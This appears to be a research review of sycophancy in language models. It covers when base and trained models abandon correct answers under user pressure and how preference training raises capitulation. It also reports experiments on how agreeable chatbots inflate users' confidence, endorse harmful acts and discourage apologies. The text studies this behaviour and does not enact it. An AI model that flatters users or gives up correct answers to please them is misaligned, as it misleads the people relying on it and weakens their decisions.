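Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 75 per cent and the user's suggested answer 25 per cent, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the user's claim divides those odds by 7.4, the suggested answer moves ahead and the model switches to it. A fine-tuned version of the model might start at 99 to 1. Even a claim that divides those odds by 20 leaves the model's own answer ahead by about 5 to 1. A count of changed answers would make the fine-tuned model look harder to influence, although the claim shifted its odds by a larger factor.

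Real models follow this pattern. Training after the base stage multiplied firmness by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on most question sets changed by only a few points. Size made much less difference. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter chat version. Firmer models also hold on to wrong answers, so a model that is hard to mislead may also be hard to correct.

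Yao and colleagues put claims such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and varied who made the claim and how forcefully. Every base model moved towards the claim, and most sources ranked in the same order of influence on the base models as on the released models trained from them. For example, a professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who was almost always wrong. The direction of the difference matched between base and released models in 196 of 200 cases, which covered ten such comparisons, four datasets and five pairs of models.

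Some of this deference has little to do with trust in the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, an endorsement from an unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention. Later training increased the extra weight that models gave to a professor or a confident user in three of the five families, and it gave models a small tendency to discount sources described as unreliable.

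The result was different when the objection came after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason or alternative answer. They sorted each model's answers into five groups by firmness. The base models they could measure mostly gave up no more than a fifth of their answers in any group, and almost none in the firmest. Most released models gave up over half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest.

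Capitulation had already appeared after SFT, but later training affected the two model families differently. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most often and preference training reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched to that option in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them switched from firm answers almost as often as from weak ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's reply as evidence should switch less often when it is surer of its answer. The chat version of Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on nearly all its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

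These experiments required a one-letter answer and lasted at most two turns. Models that reason before they answer may behave differently. The base models were also less steady on one of the four datasets, where each question had only two options.

### Why the base models gave way in one study and held in the other

Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned right answers in 59 to 78 per cent of SycEval trials, while Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept theirs when met with an objection. The objections differed, so the two results conflict much less than they appear to. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and most also offer support for it. In half of the trials, the wrong answer comes before the question, so the model has no earlier answer to abandon in that conversation. Those trials measure deference to a claim in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues also found in every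 base model.

Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1, the starting point for Tülu 3. It switched answers in 59 per cent of trials on SycEval. Yao and colleagues found that it switched about half the time when the user replied with a named alternative, however firm its answer had been. The figures are close, given how much the tests differ.

The wording of the prompt probably raised the base models' SycEval scores as well. Base models have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues wrote the conversation as plain text: the question, the model's answer and the user's rebuttal, followed by the label "Revised Answer:". That label should make a different answer more likely even if the model has no tendency to agree with users. The trained models received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, so some of the apparent improvement between the base and SFT checkpoints may come from the change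 in format.

Studies disagree about how training affects a model's response when the user names an alternative answer. Yao and colleagues found that trained models mostly gave way more than their base versions, whereas Tülu 3's overall SycEval score fell. Its results on the medical questions alone fit Yao and colleagues' finding better, rising from 61 per cent to 80 per cent after SFT and ending at 72 per cent. The maths questions pulled the average down. On those, the model could work through the problem again, while Yao and colleagues let models answer only with a letter.

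### Where five other studies fit

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) supports the distinction between firmness and push. The researchers tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, using claims that came before the answer. On the same questions, base models switched to a wrong answer 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models switched less often because they were more confident in the truth. Relative to that confidence, they were not detectably harder to push.

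The benefit of tuning also depended on model size. In pairs of models above 7 billion parameters, the tuned version was reliably more robust when each model faced the kind of pressure that affected it most. Results were mixed in smaller pairs, and where tuning did harm, the share of answers the model gave up rose by a median of 42 percentage points. Most studies of training stages use models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

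*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave base and chat models from five families the same questions with misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or a false earlier reply by the assistant. In four families, the base model changed its answer on less than 5 per cent as many questions as the chat model did. Llama 3.1's base version changed its answer on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for the chat version.

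These figures are counts rather than rates, and they include only questions the model answered correctly without the cue. A base model that rarely gave a right answer in this format would therefore have few chances to switch. De Marez and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using questions that both versions could answer. Gupta and colleagues also left out "Are you sure?" challenges, so their study provides little evidence about capitulation.

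Their measurements of internal states fit better with the other studies. They tested whether a simple readout of a base model's internal state could distinguish questions on which the chat version later gave in from those on which it kept its answer. The readout scored 0.70 when the prompt contained a suggested answer and 0.54 when it did not, where 0.5 is chance. For the other cues, the scores were 0.54 and 0.52. Base models thus carry some trace of deference to a suggestion, even where few of their answers change.

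In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model switched more often than the chat version. The developers had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this might explain the result, but they could not test it. If they are right, a recent base model is an unreliable guide to what models learn from human writing, because some of its habits may come from chatbots.

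Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that agreement with the user rose most during preference training. They asked Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer, then objected in 11 ways, for example by telling it that it was wrong and should admit the mistake. The model gave up 12 per cent of its right answers after SFT and 32 per cent after preference training. For the same two checkpoints, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval and 2.2 points on opinions. The measured effect of preference training can therefore vary widely between tests of the same model.

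Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also studied Olmo 3, but looked at its internal states throughout pretraining. They had the model write about a character who either flattered people or did not, and computed a "sycophancy direction", the average difference between its internal states in the two cases. They could extract a usable direction after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and adding it to the finished chat model still made the model's answers more sycophantic.

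A model that can portray a flatterer doesn't necessarily behave like one. Similarly, the network in Andreas's experiment learned to write as several kinds of author without settling on any of them. Later training may make the assistant more or less like the flatterer. In Olmo 3, adding the direction had less effect after preference training, yet Blank and colleagues found that capitulation more than doubled at that stage. The strength of this representation therefore seems to be a poor guide to how often the model capitulates.

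*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) probably does not belong in this debate. Yao and colleagues cite it as showing that small base models give way to an objection about half the time. But "base" in its results seems to mean a model without the researchers' intervention, and the sample replies, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!", read like those of a chat model. The paper shows that, when challenged, Gemma 3 abandoned 41 per cent of its right answers and Llama 3.2 abandoned 52 per cent, but not at which stage of training these small models learned to do so.

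### What happens when researchers change the training

Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appears, but it doesn't isolate the cause because consecutive stages differ in data, method and amount of training. Blank and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by repeating Olmo 3's preference training with different data.

For about half of the original preference pairs, the developers labelled a large model's answer (Qwen3-32B) as preferred and a small model's answer (Qwen3-0.6B) as rejected, without having a person or model compare the two. The large model was generally better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to capitulate. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on pairs of this kind, its capitulation rate rose from 12 per cent to 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

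They then trained 15 versions with different pairs of models as teachers. Preference training rewards the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so they compared each version's capitulation rate with

log(capitulation rate of the preferred teacher / capitulation rate of the rejected teacher).

This measure is zero if both teachers capitulate equally often, 3.1 for the original Qwen pair and −3.1 for the swapped pair. It accounted for 76 per cent of the variation among the trained models. Other traits may contribute, because the teachers that capitulated more were often also larger and more capable.

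The training data contained no obvious examples that would teach a model to give in to users. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and users made a factual correction in just 11 examples. In those cases the user mostly wanted missing facts added, and both answers made the requested change. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples did little to reduce the tendency to give in. The tendency seems to come from the small effects of many innocuous answers, which would make its source very hard to find by reading the data.

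The increase depended on the training method as well as the answers. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in capitulation, while six other methods that use both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. But preference training does not always raise capitulation. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from a wider range of models, slightly reduced it. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

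This is strong evidence that preference training can cause capitulation, but it only partly supports the approval view, because the effect did not require anyone to prefer an agreeable answer. Human approval may still have played a part earlier, in the training of Qwen3-32B, which the experiment did not examine. Swapping the labels is not an obvious remedy, because it trained Olmo 3 to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The test also included only questions that Olmo 3 had answered correctly, so a model that rejected every correction would have scored perfectly.

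Training a language model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic and less accurate, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that Yang and colleagues cite. This fits the rise in validation at SFT, and it suggests that developers may teach deference when they are only trying to make a model friendlier.

Wei and colleagues used training to reduce sycophancy. They wrote synthetic examples in which a user agreed or disagreed with a claim known to be true or false, regardless of which it was. Because the user's opinion carried no information about the answer, a model could learn to ignore it. After a short round of fine-tuning on these examples, models agreed less with users on new prompts.

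*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used a more targeted method called pinpoint tuning. It identified the attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another) that most affected whether the model gave way, then fine-tuned them. Genadi and colleagues changed the output of such heads while the model was running, with no further training. This cut Llama 3.2's capitulation rate from 52 per cent to 25, but Gemma 3's only from 41 to 34. Pushing Gemma 3 towards truthfulness instead made its answers more accurate without reducing capitulation, which suggests that knowing the answer and standing by it are partly separate.

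If fine-tuning stops a model from agreeing too readily with users, that reveals little about where the habit came from, because fine-tuning could remove a habit learned in either pretraining or preference training. Fixes may also work against each other. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it less firm, and so easier to talk out of a right answer.

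None of these stage studies changed the pretraining corpus while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show what web text contributes. Researchers could test this by pretraining two copies of a model on discussion threads that differ only in how often people agree. The threads should predate chatbots. Both copies should then go through identical SFT and preference training, with tests of stated opinions, named alternatives and bare objections after each stage. If both learned to give in at SFT, the agreement in web discussions would not be the reason. The models would need to be fairly large, since De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning can have the opposite effect on small ones.

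## Do people come away more convinced of what they already believed?

A chatbot can agree with people without changing what they think, so researchers have to measure the effects on people as well as the chatbot's answers. They have looked at four outcomes: stronger conviction, more extreme attitudes, greater trust in the chatbot, and changes in behaviour, such as joining a campaign. Someone who favours a small carbon tax may become surer that a small tax is right, which is stronger conviction, or may come to want a large one, which is a more extreme attitude. Any of the four can change while the others stay the same.

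Many experiments compare a chatbot that researchers told to agree with users to one they told to disagree, so a difference between the groups could come entirely from the people who heard disagreement. Measuring the effect of ordinary chatbots requires one group that uses a chatbot without special instructions and another that does not discuss the subject with a chatbot.

### How agreeable evidence misleads a careful reasoner

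Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic chatbot can make people overconfident even if they have no confirmation bias. They imagine a perfect Bayesian, someone who gives each hypothesis h a probability and updates it correctly after seeing evidence d:

P(h | d) is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h).

The user tells the chatbot which hypothesis they favour. An unbiased chatbot ignores this and gives examples that reflect the world as it is, while a sycophantic one gives examples that fit what the hypothesis predicts. The user mistakes the sycophantic chatbot's examples for a fair sample of the world, and this mistake alone is enough to mislead them.

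Suppose a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are acceptable, and it can only be one of two rules. The broad rule, which is the true one, accepts any three even numbers. The narrow rule accepts only even numbers that go up in steps of two, which make up one in ten of the sets the broad rule accepts. A hundred people think the two rules are equally likely, and 50 guess the broad rule while 50 guess the narrow one.

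The 50 who guess the narrow rule all see a set like 8, 10, 12. Such a set is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so they now give the narrow rule a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent. A second example would take them to 99 per cent. Of the 50 who guess the broad rule, 45 see a set like 2, 8, 14, which rules out the narrow rule. The other five happen to see a set that goes up in steps of two, and they also move to 91 per cent. The average probability that the hundred people give to the narrow rule is now

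(55 × 10/11 + 45 × 0) / 100 = 50 per cent,

which is where it started. Everyone has become more confident, but the group is no closer to the truth. With an unbiased chatbot, 90 of the hundred would have seen a set that rules out the narrow rule, and the average would have fallen to 9 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any number of hypotheses, provided that people name each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. The chatbot does not have to say anything false. In the example, 8, 10, 12 fits the true rule, and the harm comes from the sets the chatbot leaves out.

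The argument assumes that the user doesn't know the chatbot always illustrates their guess. A user who knew this would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12 and would stay at 50 per cent. The argument also assumes that the chatbot illustrates the guess nearly every time. If it did so 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a fair example, each example would have a 36 per cent chance of ruling out the narrow rule. After three examples, only about a quarter of the people who had guessed the narrow rule would still believe it.

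To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's number task with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then gave them another set, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Participants didn't propose their own sets, as Wason's students had.

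| How the chatbot chose the next set | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot given no instructions about choosing sets did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users found the rule about a fifth as often as participants who saw random sets. Of the participants who used a version told to praise them but not told which sets to choose, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

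The experiment gives stronger evidence about discovery than about confidence. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points, and because every group used a chatbot, some of that rise could come from thinking about the problem for longer. Most of the differences in confidence arose because people in the other groups became much less sure after seeing sets that contradicted their guess. Also, 16 per cent of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. Batista and Griffiths describe the ordinary and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 12 percentage points, which is a wide margin when the rates are 6 and 8 per cent.

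Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have treated each guess as a request for verification, or continued the pattern the participant had described. Either behavior would have the same effect on the participant as flattery, but training the model to flatter less might not prevent it.

### Political attitudes

People have little invested in a rule about even numbers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked to a version of GPT-4o, and rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups. One talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one to a chatbot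 instructed to question it, and one to a chatbot with no special instructions. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. Ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on attitudes, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make them more extreme.

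The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested why agreement has an effect by having some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supply facts while others only validated or challenged the user. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who heard agreement ended up with more extreme views than people who heard disagreement. Rathje and colleagues found no such difference when the chatbots didn't supply facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

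*AI-Supported Information Seeking* studied attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates and which many people know little about. Researchers varied whether the information favoured the system and whether the tone was neutral or flattering. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. For this topic, the findings support the argument that harm comes from the choice of evidence. They also fit the search-term experiments, in which one-sided results changed beliefs. If a developer removed the flattery but kept the one-sided facts, most of the influence on political attitudes would probably remain.

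Agreement may have a small effect on attitudes partly because people who already hold a strong view have little room to move further. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had over 2,300 people rate Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then talk for about six minutes to a chatbot promoting one of them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot on the participant's own side had little effect, while Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* calls the same-side effect a slight strengthening. A supporter who starts at 95 can rise only five points, so a rating scale may miss some of the change. Questions about certainty, like those Rathje and colleagues asked, could detect some of it.

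### Who was in the right

A model's agreement can affect what someone does next in a personal conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do, then tested how that endorsement affects people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

Its best-known figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The detailed results show that this is a difference of 49 percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean 49 per cent more likely. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time and models averaged 48 points more, or about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate. On r/AmITheAsshole posts where the community had blamed the poster,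 models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The human rate there was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Models endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, if human approval of the harmful acts counts as zero. A chart in The Decoder shows individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above the 39 per cent baseline.

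The human rate is zero partly because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that the community had condemned. The advice requests give a fairer idea of the gap, though the human answers to them were popular Reddit replies and professional columnists' advice, which may be blunter than a friend's.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the average rating after an endorsing reply minus the average after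 a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large differences for a single reply or conversation, though they were smaller when the conflict was real. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person changed either rating, although people trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the endorsing group. One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

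Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism. They left out a neutral group because, they explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore cannot show that agreement made people more convinced than they were before the conversation. People who arrived thinking they were right and heard agreement may have kept that opinion, while the chatbot's criticism changed other people's minds. The finding would still matter in that case, because an adviser who never criticises removes a chance to reconsider.

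In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot would have given the worse advice. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because a large group of readers had judged them, but there participants were reacting to a stranger's dispute.

Participants trusted the endorsing replies 6 to 9 per cent more than the critical ones, and were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. They often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. If people cannot tell that a chatbot is taking their side, they are like the Bayesian who mistakes selected examples for a fair sample.

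### Ordinary advice can bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran the broadest of these experiments and got the opposite result from the one most experts expected. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Most of the 30 decisions involved real money.

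For every decision, people first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either went straight to the decision, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one with instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann measured

gap = average choice of people who leaned one way − average choice of people who leaned the other way.

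If chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour, the gap should grow. It was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and 0.81, about a fifth smaller, after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. After a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot it was 1.00, and chance could easily explain that small a difference from 1.03. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of those results were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own. The only task with even weak evidence of a wider gap was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 30.

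The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the usual measures. It agreed with and flattered users in every task, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, while 38 per cent opposed it. But it also supplied facts and correct answers, and people's errors shrank on tasks with a correct answer. This resembles the chatbot in the number example that agrees only 60 per cent of the time, although an opposing argument rarely settles a question the way a counterexample does. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77 per cent and the benefit disappeared, so sycophancy did influence people, by cancelling out the useful part of the advice.

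Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect chatbots to take their side and discount what they hear, as shoppers discount a salesperson's praise. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, although frequent users may differ in other ways. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the participants in the other experiments who called agreeing chatbots unbiased. Perhaps people discount a compliment on a savings plan more readily than reassurance about a quarrel.

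After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident that their final decision was the best one, even though their choices had moved away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether the right answer lay on one side of a fixed threshold, and found no sign that the two groups' confidence about this had moved further apart. Because people can become more confident in a view they did not hold at the start of a conversation, a rise in confidence is weak evidence of reinforcement unless researchers also record what people are confident about.

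Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to widen the gap. Their prediction may be more accurate for other subjects. One task was about how many hours to spend training a horse, which few people tie to their identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is at stake. But the chatbot was more one-sided than about three-quarters of the 102 other models to which they sent the same opening messages. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

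### Which effects are established

There is good evidence that people become more convinced of what they already believed when a chatbot is instructed to agree with them. Rathje and colleagues found that these people became more convinced than people who had talked about pets, so the difference cannot be due only to the effect of disagreement. For ordinary chatbots, the main evidence is a small rise in confidence during a number game. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became more confident, but they moved away from their starting positions.

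The evidence that chatbots make attitudes more extreme is weaker. In the gun control experiment, a chatbot instructed to agree with users changed their attitudes by less than three points. Ordinary GPT-4o produced no detectable change, and ordinary advice made decisions less extreme. A chatbot instructed to argue against a belief, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories, can move people much further than agreement does in any of these studies.

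The finding that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them than when it disagrees is fairly secure, because several teams found it with different models and subjects. But adding more agreement may not keep increasing trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that ratings levelled off once a chatbot was as agreeable as an ordinary GPT model.

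Effects on behaviour are least certain in personal life. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and what they wrote, but did not observe whether anyone later apologised. Conlon and Schwardmann observed real choices, mostly with money at stake, but those choices moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models reinforced users' beliefs.

### Whether small effects add up

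These experiments mostly measured people within minutes of a single conversation, while many users return to a chatbot every day. The effect over months depends on how quickly the change from each conversation fades. Suppose every agreeable conversation makes an attitude 2.7 points more extreme. If nothing faded, ten conversations would add 27 points. If half of the accumulated change disappeared before the next conversation, the total would never exceed 5.4 points. Measuring people straight after one conversation cannot distinguish between these cases.

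Some effects do last. In the first experiments on conspiracy theories, the fall in belief after one conversation had barely faded two months later.

The effect of everyday agreement may fade faster because the agreement is less concentrated. In those conversations, the model argued against a single belief and answered the person's own reasons for holding it. An ordinary chatbot can agree with a user about a subject only when it comes up, and someone who mostly wants help with emails might discuss a given policy a handful of times in a year.

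Reinforcement also differs from those conversations in that the chatbot takes the user's side. People are less critical of evidence that supports their views, as the capital punishment experiments showed, so supportive remarks might persuade them when opposing ones would not. But people who already hold a view have less room to become more convinced of it.

Slow reinforcement could also occur without any change in a person's views. Two people might support a policy that later turns out badly. One hears the new evidence from a chatbot and gradually drops the policy, while the other hears only reassurance and keeps supporting it. The second person would give the same survey answer at the start and end of the year, so a researcher who looked only for change would report no effect. To detect this reinforcement, researchers would need to compare people whose chatbots offer opposing evidence unprompted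 with people whose chatbots do not, on a question where the facts are changing.

People also choose which chatbot to talk to, but short experiments with random assignment remove that choice. When Rathje and colleagues let participants choose, the participants consistently preferred the chatbot that agreed with them to the one that challenged them. Over months, people who most enjoy agreement might get the most of it. There is little evidence from ordinary use. The researcher Calacci noted, in a Penn State article about how models mirror users' politics, that nobody yet knows the benefits or risks of extended interaction with models that resemble their users.

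### Delusions as the extreme case

Some users have come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made a great discovery or uncovered a hidden plot. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a formal model by Chandra and colleagues (2026) of how this could happen to an ideal Bayesian. A user suggests, for example, that stock prices follow a secret pattern. The chatbot affirms it, the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The belief grows more extravagant with each round, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's analysis people become surer of the hypothesis they started with.

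A model like this shows that such a spiral can begin even if the user is not ill or gullible. It can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen, because that depends on how consistently real chatbots agree with users and how much users discount that agreement. Friends, failed predictions and other sources of information can also interrupt the process.

The transcript in a case report can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, what it said, and whether the user's claims grew bolder afterwards, but not what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Becoming ill may itself lead someone to seek out long conversations. Some cases are also bound to be coincidences because chatbots have so many users. If one person in 10,000 developed a delusional illness each year for unrelated reasons, a service with a billion users would have 100,000 such users a year, and many of their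 transcripts would contain delusions.

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds without putting anyone at risk. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants and a model graded how far the chatbot encouraged or resisted disordered and conspiratorial thinking. The researchers ran the conversations through both the API, which most tests use, and the ordinary chat window, which the public uses. In a simulation at Georgia Tech, a simple instruction reduced the reinforcement of delusions.

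Simulated users face no consequences from their beliefs, so a developer would still need to test whether such an instruction helps real users. It could add the instruction for a randomly chosen half of its users, then compare how often long conversations in each half show a belief growing more extreme.

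## Do model outputs carry the bias back into future training data?

People publish text that models helped them write, and developers collect web pages to train new models. If models favour what their users already believe, that bias might grow stronger with each generation. For that to happen, people must publish text based on the biased answers, developers' filters must keep that text, and the next model must learn the bias from it.

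The last of these steps is less straightforward than it looks. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power each publish a one-sided blog post that a chatbot helped them write. Neither post includes the conversation with the chatbot, so they teach the next model no more about agreeing with people than older one-sided pages do. If supporters publish more than opponents, the model may come to favor nuclear power, but to learn to agree with users, it needs to see a person's opinion together with the reply. Companies have many such exchanges in their chat records, so training on those records could also carry the bias back.

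### How much of the web models now write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrects for errors made by AI-text detectors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

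*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. The study used one of the same detectors but counted only the pages it flagged, which probably explains part of the difference. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was over a third. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

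Estimates for new text are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35 per cent of new websites as written or assisted by AI by mid-2025. The company Graphite found that about half of new articles were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). The total amount of AI text online can still grow, because new pages accumulate and Graphite counted only articles.

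These figures are upper limits on how much bias model outputs could carry back into training data, because most of this text probably takes no side on any issue. Visokay and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the growth to the least-linked sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A dog-walking company's home page, for example, is unlikely to discuss immigration. Ceron and colleagues found a political lean in only about 6 per cent of documents in the corpus for Olmo 3.

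Filters could make the share of AI-written text in training data higher or lower than on the web. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that AI-written articles do much worse in search than human-written ones, but a crawler can still collect pages that few people read. Some widely used filters also favour pages that resemble chatbot answers.

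Dolezal and colleagues looked for effects of AI text on web content. Texts from AI sites were 33 per cent more similar to one another than human texts were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. The researchers found no significant sign that the web had become less accurate. Their results suggest more uniform and cheerful writing, which is not the same as writing that agrees with the reader. Some of the cheerfulness may come from which sites use AI, since a company selling something has reason to sound positive whoever writes its pages.

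### When a lean grows, settles or fades

A simple recursion shows how much the share of human text matters. Let b be the lean of the current model on some question, h the lean of fresh human text, and f the share of the next model's training text that is fresh and human. Let g be the gain, meaning how far the lean of the model text that reaches the next corpus exceeds the model's own. A gain of 1.2 makes the lean 20 per cent stronger. If the next model copies the average of its training text, then

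next b = f × h + (1 − f) × g × b.

Each round multiplies the inherited lean by (1 − f) × g. If this multiplier is below one, the lean settles at

f × h / (1 − (1 − f) × g),

which is zero if the human text has no lean. If the multiplier is above one, the lean grows until something outside the formula stops it. The table shows what happens when human text has a lean of 0.10.

| Fresh human text | Gain | Multiplier | Outcome |
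|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1.2 | 0.29 | Settles at 0.107 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.60 | Settles at 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | Settles at 0.083 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.08 | Grows |
| 76% | 5.0 | 1.20 | Grows |

If 24 per cent of the training text came from models, the gain would have to exceed 4.2 for the bias to grow without limit. If half did, the gain would have to exceed 2. Below those levels, the loop still has a limited effect.

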